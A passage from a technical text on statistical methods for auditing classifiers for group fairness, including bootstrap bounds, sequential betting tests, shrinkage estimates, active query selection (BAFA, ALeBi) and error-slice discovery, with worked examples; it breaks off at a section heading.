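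With ten groups and a limit of 10%, the thresholds for the four smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. If those p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.021 and 0.035, and the others are all above 0.12, the procedure flags those four groups. Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.01 for every group, would flag two. The weaker guarantee becomes a strict one when the classifier has no real violations. As *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out, every flag is then false, so limiting the false discovery rate means limiting the chance of even one flag.

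Statistical corrections reduce the risk of falsely accusing a classifier's operator of disparities, but they don't help auditors assess groups too small to test. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, marks such groups as too small instead of testing them, and reports the smallest difference the audit could have detected. According to its documentation, a test with too few cases provides no evidence that a group is treated equally. Without these details about group size and detectable differences, a reader could mistake "no significant disparity" for evidence of equal treatment.

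### Bounding many gaps at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a method that puts bounds on the gaps of many groups simultaneously. It needs only the classifier's outputs and the true outcomes on cases outside the training set. They define a group's gap as the average of some measure within the group minus a target. The measure could be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and the target could be the error rate for everyone. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

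1. Compute every group's gap on the audit set, which contains n cases.
2. Draw n cases at random from the audit set, returning each to the pool after drawing it, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. Recompute every group's gap on this resample.
3. For each group, subtract the original gap from the resampled one and multiply the difference by a factor that depends on the group's size. Record the largest result across all groups.
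4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and find the value t that only 5% of the recorded maximums exceed.
5. Undo the size factor to turn t into a margin for each group, and subtract the margin from the group's original gap to get a lower bound. The same steps with the signs reversed give upper bounds.

This is a form of the bootstrap, which uses resamples of the data in place of fresh samples from the population. Because step 3 records the largest deviation across groups, the resulting bounds hold for all groups together with about 95% probability. The method also accounts for overlap between groups. For example, "women" and "women under 25" share many members, so their gaps tend to rise and fall together across resamples. The Bonferroni correction does not account for this overlap, so it is often stricter than necessary.

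The size factor keeps very small groups, whose estimates vary widely between resamples, from determining t for every group. In the basic version, the margin is t divided by the square of the group's share of the audit set. A group with 10% of the cases then gets a margin 16 times as wide as a group with 40%, which is too wide to be useful in practice. A rescaled version makes the margin shrink with the square root of group size, as in an ordinary confidence interval, for all groups above a chosen minimum size. The smaller group's margin is then only twice as wide, but the largest groups' margins are slightly wider than in the basic version.

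An auditor can certify a group when the upper bound on its gap is below the tolerance, because the data then support the claim that the classifier performs adequately for that group. Cherian and Candès treat false certificates as more harmful than false flags, so they limit the chance of issuing any false certificates. To flag groups, they compute a p-value for each group from the spread of its resampled gaps and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

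The method's guarantees hold exactly only as the audit set becomes large. In one simulation with a 10% limit on the chance of any false certificate, the actual rate was 14.5% with 100 cases, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600. In another simulation, with 1,600 cases, the rescaled bounds certified 74% of the groups that deserved it, while the basic bounds certified 38%. Flagging was conservative. On census data, the share of false flags never exceeded 4.5%, against a limit of 10%.

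Cherian and Candès also applied the method to the records of 6,781 defendants whom COMPAS had scored, dividing them by race, sex and age. They looked for groups with a false positive rate more than 5 points above average, and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, they flagged mainly the young, a pattern that an audit by race alone, like the original one, could not have shown.

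The developer of COMPAS had argued that a more appropriate measure was the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. Applied to the same scores and the same people, the method certified with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, so a high-risk label was no less reliable for Black defendants. But it flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25, for whom the label was right less often.

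*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to the bootstrap. To test whether a group's gap could be a given value, such as zero, the method looks for weights on the audit cases that make the weighted gap exactly zero while staying as close to equal as possible. If the weights have to be very unequal, a gap of zero is implausible. In the paper's simulations, the method's 95% joint confidence regions contained the true gaps in 94% to 95% of runs, compared with 89% to 93% for Cherian and Candès's bootstrap. A variant of the method was also over a thousand times faster. This saves little time on a single audit, since the slowest bootstrap runs took about 50 minutes for 2,000 simulated audits, or 1.5 seconds each.

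Tang and colleagues' use of the word "certify" is more troubling, because they issue a certificate of fairness whenever the confidence interval contains zero, that is, whenever the audit fails to find a gap. By that rule, a smaller audit set makes a certificate easier to get. If the overall error rate is known to be 5%, the classifier would be certified fair to the earlier group with 5 errors in 50 cases, because the group's interval of 4% to 21% includes 5%. Yet the classifier may be wrong four times as often for that group as on average. Under a rule like Cherian and Candès's, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the group would get no certificate, because its gap could be as large as 16 points.

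### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

All these methods require the auditor to fix the number of cases in advance. If the first 200 queries show a very large gap, running another 2,000 wastes money and delays a remedy. However, running an ordinary test after every batch of queries and stopping at the first significant result makes a false positive more likely.

A 5% test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the auditor checks the results once, at a point chosen beforehand. Each further check is another opportunity for a false alarm, and an auditor who stops at the first significant result never sees the later data that might have reversed it. With five evenly spaced checks, the overall false alarm rate is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. An auditor who keeps checking indefinitely will eventually find a significant gap even if the groups' true error rates are equal.

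*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the classifier is unfair. To audit the hospital tool's false negative rates, the auditor takes one ill patient from each group in every round. Before seeing the results, the gambler chooses a fraction λ of their money to stake on B's patient being the one the tool misses. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ if the tool misses only B's patient, and by 1 − λ if it misses only A's. If the tool misses both or neither, the wealth stays the same.

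If the tool misses ill patients equally often in both groups, wins and losses are equally likely, and no betting strategy can be expected to make a profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches $20 to 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every round and declare a gap as soon as the wealth reaches $20, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. For a significance level α, the threshold is 1/α.

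With the hospital tool's actual rates, a gambler who always staked half their money would win about 51% of rounds, lose 3% and break even in the rest. Eight wins without a loss would turn $1 into $25.60, and on average the audit would end after about 18 pairs of ill patients. Chugg and colleagues' gambler starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it based on earlier results. This takes longer here, but the auditor doesn't need to know the size or direction of the gap. The expected number of rounds is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap about quadruples the number of rounds. If the audit allows a tolerance, the number of rounds depends in the same way on how far the gap exceeds that tolerance.

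Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a common statistical test repeated after each batch, using credit, census and insurance data. The ordinary test had a greatly inflated false alarm rate unless it was corrected for repeated looks, and the correction made it slow to detect real gaps. The betting test stayed within its promised rate and almost always stopped soonest for any given false alarm rate. When the researchers replaced a fair classifier with an unfair one after 400 rounds, the betting test detected the change and kept its guarantee, while the corrected test sometimes exceeded its limit on false alarms. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends the approach to several streams of decisions at once. A betting audit of this kind can only end in a finding of unfairness, so if the classifier is fair, the audit continues until its budget runs out.

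Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed a sequential test that can find a classifier compliant as well as in violation. After each query, it compares two pairs of group rates: the pair that best fits the results so far with a gap above the tolerance, and the pair that best fits them with a gap within it. The test statistic, a generalised likelihood ratio, is the logarithm of how many times more probable the results are under the first pair than under the second. The audit stops and reports a violation if the statistic reaches 2.77 (the results are 16 times as probable under the first pair), or reports compliance if it falls to −1.56 (they are 4.75 times as probable under the second). Otherwise it continues, up to 4,000 queries.

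Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the classifier has so far accepted 100 of 250 men and 60 of 250 women. The best-fitting acceptance rates are 40% for men and 24% for women. The best-fitting rates within the tolerance are about 34% and 29%. The first pair makes these results about 34 times as probable as the second pair does, so the statistic is 3.5 and the audit ends by finding a violation.

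The table lists the earlier query counts for one income classifier alongside those for equal opportunity and for the same model design trained on the Adult data. All the audits compared men and women with a tolerance of 5 points, and each count is averaged over 20 runs.

| Dataset and measure | Actual gap | Queries with decisions | With scores | With logits | Correct verdicts with decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
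| Newer census data, selection rate | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 | 75% |
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 | 100% |
| Newer census data, true positive rate | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 (mostly no verdict) | 70% |
| Adult, true positive rate | 7.5 points | 2,751 (mostly no verdict) | 2,757 (mostly no verdict) | 2,512 (mostly no verdict) | 20% |

Using scores or logits saved queries in the statistical parity audits but did not reliably help in the equal opportunity audits. When the decision-based test failed, it was usually because it reached no conclusion, and only rarely because it reached a wrong one. A conventional test that used all the available queries, up to 4,000, was right at least 95% of the time in every row. The sequential test is therefore a good choice when the gap is far from the tolerance and a poor one when the two are close. Its stopping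 thresholds also come from a simpler kind of test, so unlike testing by betting, it has no proven limit on false alarms.

Equal opportunity audits need more queries, which Pitsiorlas and colleagues attribute to the smaller pool of usable cases. Only people who actually earn over $50,000 count, and the Adult test data contain 3,362 of them. The researchers selected these people beforehand, so every query was informative. An auditor who learned the true outcome only after each query would also use queries on people who turned out not to count.

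But the table exaggerates the difference between the two measures. In the Adult data, the selection-rate gap is 12.2 points above the tolerance, while the gap in true positive rates is only 2.5 points above it. If the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of that distance, this alone would make the second audit need about 23 times as many cases. Singh and colleagues calculated that the true positive rate needed 1.6 times as many cases despite a slightly larger gap, which is probably a better guide to the effect of the measure itself.

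### Borrowing strength across small groups

Combining attributes shrinks groups quickly. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a dataset of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women in the dataset, 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic. Eight of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and race or ethnicity have fewer than ten members. Auditors often leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category, and either choice can hide a failure.

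Separate estimates for tiny groups are also misleading when compared with each other, because the group with the highest measured error rate usually has a lower true rate. If 20 groups of 50 people all have a true error rate of 10%, there is a 70% chance that at least one will show an error rate of 18% or more.

Shrinkage methods respond by pulling each group's estimate towards a value based on more data, such as the overall error rate. In the simplest version, the estimate is

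w × (group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n),

where τ² is the variance of the true rates across groups, σ² is the variance of a single case and n is the group's size. Suppose the overall error rate is 10%, σ² is 0.09 and true rates typically vary by 5 points, so that τ² is 0.0025. If the classifier is wrong for 2 of 6 people in a group, w is 0.14 and the estimate falls from 33% to 13%. If it is wrong for 200 of 600, w is 0.94 and the estimate is 32%. The method accepts some bias in exchange for much less random error.

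Herlihy and colleagues also use the structure of the groups. Their regression model estimates each group's rate from an overall level, an effect for each attribute and an effect for the particular combination of attributes, and it penalises large effects. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can then use data from the other 614 women over 80 and from other Hispanic patients. With enough data, the combination effect lets the model reproduce the group's own rate. In their tests, the method was considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups.

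*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar structure but sets the amount of shrinkage with a formula that estimates the method's error from the audit data, without holding any cases back. It can also use data from other customers of the same model, who need to share only group averages and counts. In a test on an income classifier trained in California, the other 49 states and Puerto Rico served as the customers. Sharing data across them typically halved the estimation error and helped in 48 of the 50 places. A regulator who audits one product at several operators could presumably benefit in the same way.

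Khodak and colleagues warn, however, that shrinking estimates towards a common value makes groups look more alike than they are, which can lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found the same problem in educational assessments, where heavy pooling increased the estimation error for very small groups when the groups they borrowed from were different.

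In *Gender Shades*, Face++ had an error rate of 34.5% for darker women. If the effects of skin tone and sex simply added up, its error rates for the other three groups would imply a rate of 0.7 + 6.0 − 0.8, or 5.9%. If the audit set had contained only a handful of darker women, a shrinkage method would have pulled their estimate towards the other groups and concealed much of the failure.

Herlihy and colleagues suggest testing whether a model without combination effects fits the data. The test would easily have detected the problem with the hundreds of darker-skinned women in the real audit, but might well have missed it with only six. An auditor who had only six and relied on the shrunken estimate would therefore need to recruit more darker-skinned women before clearing the product.

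## Choosing queries under a limited budget

An auditor who needs 432 cases from each of ten groups submits 4,320 queries per audit, or 51,840 a year if the operator keeps updating the classifier and the auditor repeats the audit every month. Many operators charge for queries or limit how fast a user can send them. Data protection law can also limit the number of queries, because a query to a hiring or medical system often contains somebody's personal details, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need.

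Sequential tests, such as testing by betting, save queries by stopping early, but they still draw cases at random. An auditor can often save more by using the classifier's answers so far to choose the next query.

### Ruling out candidate models

Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose credit score is above a cut-off. The auditor knows that the rule has this form but doesn't know the cut-off, which could be any whole number from 0 to 99. Scores are spread evenly from 20 to 100 in group A and from 0 to 80 in group B. The auditor wants to know the gap in approval rates between the two groups to within 2 percentage points.

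If the cut-off is 50, random sampling requires about 4,500 applicants from each group. An auditor who chooses the queries needs only two applicants, one with a score of 20 and one with a score of 80. The lender rejects the first and approves the second, so the cut-off is between 20 and 79. Within that range, raising the cut-off by one lowers both groups' approval rates by 1.25 points, so the gap is always 25 points. If the lender had approved the applicant with a score of 20, the gap could have been anywhere from 0 to 24 points, and the auditor would have needed about three more queries, each halving the number of possible cut-offs.

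The version space is the set of candidate models that agree with every answer so far. Here it starts with 100 cut-offs and shrinks to 60. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) proposes choosing queries by how much they narrow the range of gaps in the version space. The auditor stops when the highest and lowest gaps among the remaining candidates differ by at most twice the tolerance, and reports the midpoint. The true model is one of those candidates, so the estimate is off by at most the tolerance.

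To find the best next query, the auditor can imagine an opponent who always gives the least helpful answer that some remaining candidate would give. For a version space V and a tolerance ε, the number of queries still needed is then

Let V be the set of candidate classifiers consistent with the answers so far, and let Cost(V) be the number of further queries needed, in the worst case, to estimate the gap between groups to within ε. If the gaps in V differ by at most 2ε, Cost(V) = 0, because the midpoint of their range is within ε of every gap in V. Otherwise, the auditor chooses the query x that minimizes the number of queries remaining after the least helpful answer y, so Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V after answer y to query x).

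The auditor submits the x that achieves the minimum. Yan and Zhang proved that no deterministic strategy has a better worst case. They also proved that, under standard assumptions, even approximating this cost takes too long when there are many candidates, so they designed a more practical method:

1. Choose a candidate that fits the answers so far as a provisional guess, and start an empty list of test inputs.
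2. Among the candidates that agree with the guess on every listed input, find the one with the highest gap and the one with the lowest.
3. If their gaps differ by more than 2ε, add inputs on which at least one of them disagrees with the guess, and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, submit the listed inputs to the real classifier. If its answers match the guess, report the midpoint of the two gaps. If they don't, return to step 1 with the new answers.

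This method also offers some protection against an operator who changes the model after the audit. If the new model is in the same family and gives the same answers to the audit's queries, its gap is still within the estimate's tolerance. For example, the lender could change many decisions by moving the cut-off from 30 to 70, and the gap would still be 25 points. A random sample doesn't protect against this, because the operator could change the decisions for everyone the auditor didn't ask about.

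Ruling out a harmful change of model can take many queries. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, the operator's model can treat every member of a group differently. Random sampling then estimates the gap to within 25 points with a small, fixed number of queries, but ruling out a harmful change requires querying about half the group.

The bigger obstacle is that the auditor has to know the model's family and the make-up of both populations. Yan and Zhang also studied only statistical parity. They showed that, for a rule that adds up d weighted features and is applied to normally distributed populations, the number of queries grows roughly with the smaller of d and 1/ε². Choosing queries therefore helps most when a rule has few features and the auditor wants a precise answer. For very flexible models, random sampling can be close to the best strategy.

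### BAFA: two surrogates for a language model

An auditor can't search through all the candidates when the classifier is a large language model. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) instead train small models, called surrogates, to imitate the large model's answers. The surrogates in their method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), are versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018.

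BAFA measures the difference in AUC between two groups. A group's AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case from that group a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so an auditor who sees the scores can use it without knowing how customers will use them. But it can miss failures. If a hate-speech filter added 0.2 to the score of every comment about one group, neither group's AUC would change, but at most cut-offs the filter would wrongly remove more harmless comments about that group.

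The auditor starts with a pool of cases whose groups and true labels are known, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Query a seed set with one case for each combination of group and true label, which makes four cases for two groups.
2. Train two surrogates to match the audited model's scores on all queried cases to within 0.01. Push one towards the highest AUC gap it can have while still matching those scores, and the other towards the lowest.
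3. Treat the two gaps as the ends of an interval. If half its width is no more than the tolerance, stop and report the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, run both surrogates on 1,000 cases from the pool that the auditor has not yet queried. Query the 16 on which their scores differ most, giving extra weight to combinations of group and label that are under-represented so far. Then return to step 2.

The cases are deliberately chosen to be unusual, so without the extra weight in step 4, their mix of groups and labels could differ greatly from the population's.

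Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two pools of about 50,000 texts. The first, CivilComments, contains reader comments from news sites, labelled for toxicity and for the groups they mention. The audited model was HateBERT, a variant of BERT trained on abusive language. The researchers deliberately biased it by flipping training labels more often for comments about Black people than for comments about white people, which produced an AUC gap of about 0.14. The second pool, Bias in Bios, contains short biographies. GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from 2025, scored how likely each person was to be a professor. The researchers added no bias to this model, and its AUC gap between men and women was between 0.02 and 0.045.

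The table compares BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws cases at random but keeps each group's share of the sample equal to its share of the pool. The middle column shows the results of keeping the surrogates but choosing queries by stratified sampling.

| Pool and tolerance | BAFA | Surrogates, stratified queries | Stratified sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
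| CivilComments, 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| Bias in Bios, 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| Bias in Bios, 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

At the stricter tolerance, BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling on CivilComments and 5 times fewer on Bias in Bios. The factor of 41 is rough, since the 95% interval for the 5,956 queries runs from 1,268 to 7,652. Most of the saving at this tolerance came from the surrogates. On CivilComments, they cut the query count by a factor of 13, and choosing the queries cut it by a further factor of 3. A more elaborate rule for choosing queries needed more queries in all four rows.

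The experiments did not use the stopping rule in step 3. The counts are the number of queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to first fall below the tolerance, which the researchers could tell only because they knew the true gap. A real auditor has to rely on the width of the interval. In tuning runs with BAFA's standard selection rule, the interval was still 0.16 to 0.18 wide on average at the end, while a tolerance of 0.02 requires a width of at most 0.04. An auditor who followed the stopping rule would probably have continued well past 144 queries.

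Bias in Bios is the more realistic test, because the surrogates were very different from the audited model and nobody had planted a large gap. After 100 queries, BAFA's average error was 0.098, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling, but by 250 queries its error was lower, at 0.022 against 0.043. BAFA's interval contained the true gap in only about a third of rounds, compared with 95% on CivilComments. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between BERT and GPT-4.1-mini, and advise against treating the interval as a guarantee in such cases. The row for a tolerance of 0.05 is a weak test, because the true gap was smaller than the tolerance, so an auditor could have sent no queries, reported no gap, and still been close enough.

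BAFA reduces the number of queries but not the amount of labelling, because it uses the group and true label of every case it might select. The auditor therefore needs both for the whole pool of 50,000 cases. Stratified sampling with 5,956 queries needs true labels for only the 5,956 cases queried.

It also takes a lot of computing. A full run of about 1,200 queries took roughly four to six hours on a high-end graphics processor, mostly to train the surrogates. If that processor cost $2 an hour, a five-hour run would cost $10. Saving 5,812 queries would be worth that if each query cost more than about 0.2 cents, but saving only 64, as in the last row, would be worth it only if each cost more than about 16 cents.

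### ALeBi: auditing without copying the model

Operators have their own reason to limit queries, because anyone who collects enough of a model's answers can train a copy on them. An audit that narrows down the version space also helps to identify the model. But measuring a gap can take much less information than copying a model. Hartmann and colleagues' BERT-based copy of their hate-speech model reproduced the AUC gap reliably only after 500 to 750 queries.

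*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) measures how much an audit reveals about a model's identity as log₂(number of candidates before the audit / number of candidates after it). The lender's auditor went from 100 candidates to 60, which revealed 0.7 bits. Finding the exact cut-off would have revealed 6.6 bits without improving the estimate of the gap.

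The ALeBi method limits what the auditor sees. Each query contains one person from each group, and the operator returns only comparisons between them. With two groups, A and B, the answer is +1 if the model accepts only the person from A, −1 if it accepts only the person from B, and 0 if it accepts both or neither. The average answer equals the gap in selection rates, however the auditor pairs people up. If the model accepts 40% of A and 24% of B, the average is 0.16.

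An answer of 0 hides whether the model accepted both people or rejected both. An answer of +1 or −1 reveals both decisions, so ALeBi hides less when the model often treats the two people differently. It also needs the operator's cooperation, because ordinary black-box access returns a decision for each person, and an auditor who computes the comparisons from those decisions has already seen what the method is supposed to hide. ALeBi is therefore better suited to a regulator who can agree on a special interface with the operator than to a journalist who uses the public one.

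ALeBi's version space contains comparison rules, which Ajarra and Basu call bias probes. A model that accepts everyone and a model that rejects everyone have the same comparison rule, so the auditor never uses a query to tell them apart. The auditor draws pairs at random, skips any pair on which all the remaining rules agree, and submits the others. After each answer, the auditor eliminates the rules that conflict with it. At the end, the auditor picks any remaining rule and calculates the gap from it.

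The number of queries this takes depends mainly on what Ajarra and Basu call the multi-star number. This is the largest number of pairs for which some rule in the family can have its answer changed on any one pair while its answers on the others stay the same. The auditor can rule out each such change only by checking that pair. If the multi-star number is finite and the auditor wants high precision, the number of queries needed is roughly proportional to it, and still higher precision adds only a few more. If it is infinite, choosing queries has no guaranteed advantage over learning the comparison rule from random pairs.

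Ajarra and Basu prove that learning comparisons can be much easier than learning the model. For a simple family of models that divide a plane with a straight line, the corresponding number is infinite for the models themselves and three for their comparison rules. But the result assumes the auditor can pair each person only with the one at a right angle to them in the plane. If the auditor can pair anyone with anyone, the advantage disappears, because pairing each person with their exact opposite reveals every individual decision. Auditors therefore can't count on this advantage in practice.

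The experiments used small models trained on COMPAS data, German credit records and student records. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi's estimates of the selection-rate gap were generally much more accurate than those from random sampling. Reconstructing the model sometimes did even better, with almost no error, when the true model was among the candidates and the auditor found it. On COMPAS data, ALeBi's error was 0.00002 and that of Yan and Zhang's method was 0.00005, a difference of no practical importance. All these methods except random sampling assume that the true model, or its comparison rule, is among the candidates, which an auditor usually can't be sure of with a commercial product.

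ALeBi also estimates how the gap varies with people's other characteristics. In the COMPAS data, the gap was larger for non-white people with several previous arrests. In the student data, the gap between the sexes was larger among students who had failed classes. An auditor can use these patterns to decide where to look next, but they don't show that arrests or failed classes cause the gap.

ALeBi exposed far fewer individual decisions than reconstruction or Yan and Zhang's method. Ajarra and Basu also argue that copying a model from comparisons is hard. They prove that deciding whether a limited set of comparisons can identify every model on a list is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. This result offers limited protection because it concerns the hardest cases, and a particular model may be easy to identify. Someone who wants a useful copy also doesn't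 need the smallest possible set of queries or an exact match.

A variant of ALeBi is designed for operators who falsify some of their answers. For each pair, the auditor also submits many similar pairs and uses the most common answer. On COMPAS data, falsifying answers with a probability of 40% raised the average error only from 0.019 to 0.021. However, the method can require many queries. Suppose an audit needs 100 reliable answers, and similar pairs have a 5% chance of differing in their true answers. To be 95% sure that all 100 are right, the formula in the paper requires 33 queries per answer if the operator falsifies 10% of answers, and 847 if it falsifies 40%. The method also assumes that the operator falsifies each answer with a probability below one half, whatever the pair. If an operator always lied about a particular kind of applicant, the most common answer for those applicants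 would be false.

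## Finding failing groups that nobody named in advance

The audits described so far compare groups that the auditor listed beforehand. A classifier can also fail for a group that nobody listed, such as patients X-rayed from the side. To find such a group, the auditor has to look for a pattern in the errors.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the task roughly as follows. Given a fixed classifier and labelled cases from outside its training data, find a slice S for which

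error rate in S > overall error rate + ε,

where ε is a margin that the auditor chooses, and whose members share something a person can recognise. Without that last condition the task would be trivial. The set of all misclassified cases has an error rate of 100%, but it gives no clue about whom the classifier will fail next.

### Searching a table of attributes

The search is easiest when a table lists each case's attributes, such as age band, sex and type of scanner. The auditor can then define a slice by a list of conditions, for example women over 80 whose images came from a portable scanner. But the number of possible slices grows quickly with the number of attributes. A slice can fix each attribute at one value or leave it open, so 10 attributes with five values each give 6^10 − 1 slices, or about 60 million. Twenty such attributes give about 3.7 quadrillion.

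Most of these slices contain hardly any cases, and a search can take advantage of that. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, give each slice the score

α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of cases / number in slice − 1).

The first term rewards a high error rate, the second penalises a small slice, and α sets the balance between them. The full dataset scores 0, and the search reports only slices that score higher. In the hospital example, with α at 0.95, group B scores 2.0 and the ill patients in B score 9.0. With α at 0.5, both scores are negative, so the search would report neither. A finding of no failing slices therefore means little without the search's settings.

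By default, SliceLine also ignores slices smaller than 32 cases or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. This minimum lets it skip most combinations, because adding a condition to a slice can remove cases but never add any. If 90 of the hospital's 10,000 patients are women over 80, that slice is below the minimum of 100, and so is every narrower slice within it.

Adding a condition can't increase the number of errors in a slice either. With α at 0.95, a slice of 100 patients needs at least 27 errors to score above zero, and a larger slice needs more. The search can therefore drop any slice with 26 errors or fewer, along with all the smaller slices within it. It can't use the error rate this way, because the rate may rise or fall with each added condition.

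Sagadeeva and Boehm ran the search on 192 million advertising records with 76 million distinct attribute values. Only 209 of those values were common enough to consider, and checking combinations of up to six took less than 45 minutes on a computer cluster. On three other datasets they had to stop at combinations of three or four values, because too many remained after pruning.

### Why a search can miss a failing group

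An audit should search combinations of attributes, because testing each attribute separately can miss failures that affect only a combination. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, recall a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The court refused to let them sue specifically as Black women, partly because it was concerned that protected classes would multiply. Suppose that 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply to a company, which hires 50 of the Black men, 50 of the white women and nobody else. The hiring rate is 25% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but 0% for Black women.

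Hsu and colleagues measure the harm to a group as the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate, multiplied by its share of the population. For Black women here, the harm is 25 points × 0.25, or 6.25 points. The same measure works for errors if misclassification rates replace selection rates.

An auditor would like an algorithm that always finds the group with the greatest harm. Michael Kearns and colleagues proved that for rich classes of groups, such as all combinations of attributes, finding this group is as hard as agnostic learning. An agnostic learning algorithm receives labelled examples and must find a rule that fits them almost as well as the best rule in some class, even if no rule in the class fits perfectly. The problems are closely related because a rule that defines a group with many errors can also be used to predict errors. Computer scientists know efficient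 algorithms for agnostic learning only with very simple classes of rules, and most believe that none exist for richer classes.

Hsu and colleagues found a partial solution for cases where every feature follows a normal distribution and a group consists of everyone whose weighted sum of features is above a cut-off. If the cut-off is at the average, an efficient algorithm can get as close as the auditor likes to the worst-off group. But every such group contains exactly half the population. If the cut-off can be anywhere, so that the groups include small minorities, then assuming a well-known problem in cryptography is hard, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful answer or even reliably tell whether a harmed group exists.

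These results concern the hardest cases, and searches like SliceLine often work well on real tabular data. But an auditor can't treat a search that finds no failing group as proof that a classifier is fair. Hsu and colleagues make the same objection to audits that rely on commercial optimisation software, which is fast partly because it takes shortcuts that can miss a solution.

### Predicting the classifier's errors

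If a failing group is a rule that predicts errors, an auditor can look for one by training a model to predict them. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, do this with a simple model and a small labelled sample. They write f(x) for the classifier's score on case x, between 0 and 1, and y(x) for the true class. The difference f(x) − y(x) is the residual. A classifier is multiaccurate for a collection of tests C if

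E[c(x) × (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α for every test c in C,

where E is the average over the population. A test can be as simple as membership of a group, with c equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The formula then limits the group's average residual multiplied by its share of the population. A second test with −1 for members catches scores that are too low.

The auditor doesn't have to write down the tests. The audit works as follows:

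1. Compute the residual for every case in the labelled sample.
2. Train a simple model h, such as a linear formula or a shallow decision tree, to predict the residual from the case's features.
3. Estimate the average of h(x) × (f(x) − y(x)), ideally on cases that step 2 did not use. If it exceeds α, the classifier fails the audit.
4. Look at the cases for which h predicts the largest residuals, positive or negative. They show where the classifier goes wrong.

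Residuals with opposite signs can partly cancel and hide a failure. If the hospital tool's decisions are used as scores, group B has 110 missed patients with a residual of −1 and 40 false alarms with a residual of +1. The average residual is only −0.07, even though the group's error rate is 15%. Kim and colleagues also audit positive and negative predictions separately, which prevents the cancellation. Among the patients the tool did not flag, 110 of 870 in B were ill (12.6%), compared with 126 of 7,182 in A (1.8%).

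Kim and colleagues tested the method on a network they had trained to predict people's sex from photographs. They audited it with 855 of the *Gender Shades* portraits, without giving the auditing model data on skin tone, and kept 415 others for testing. The three test portraits with the largest predicted errors all showed women. After one round of correction, the top three all showed darker-skinned women. The portraits with the smallest predicted errors showed men in suits, which suggests that the network used suits to identify men.

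The same predictions can repair the classifier's outputs without retraining it. The corrected score is proportional to f(x) × e^(−ηh(x)), where η sets the size of the step. This lowers scores that h predicts are too high and raises those it predicts are too low. The auditor then repeats the audit on the corrected scores, with fresh cases each time, until they pass. Since the method needs only scores, a hospital could apply it to a purchased tool without the supplier's help.

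The table compares this repair with retraining the network's last two layers, which requires white-box access.

| Test portraits | Original error rate | After correcting scores | After retraining last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Darker women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Darker men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Lighter women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

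The correction also raised error rates for some groups. The increase for darker men amounts to about two people, but on a larger set of 6,880 photographs, the error rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%, while the rate for women fell from 23.1% to 11.3%. Kim and colleagues' "do no harm" theorem limits a group's new error rate to three times the old one plus a small allowance, which allows increases like these.

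An auditing model can find only groups that its input features distinguish. Kim and colleagues gave theirs an embedding instead of raw pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises an image so that similar images have similar lists. On the *Gender Shades* portraits, an embedding from a separate network led to a better repair of the classifier than the classifier's own internal layers did. An auditor with black-box access, who cannot see those layers, is therefore not at an obvious disadvantage here.

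### Grouping the errors first and naming them afterwards

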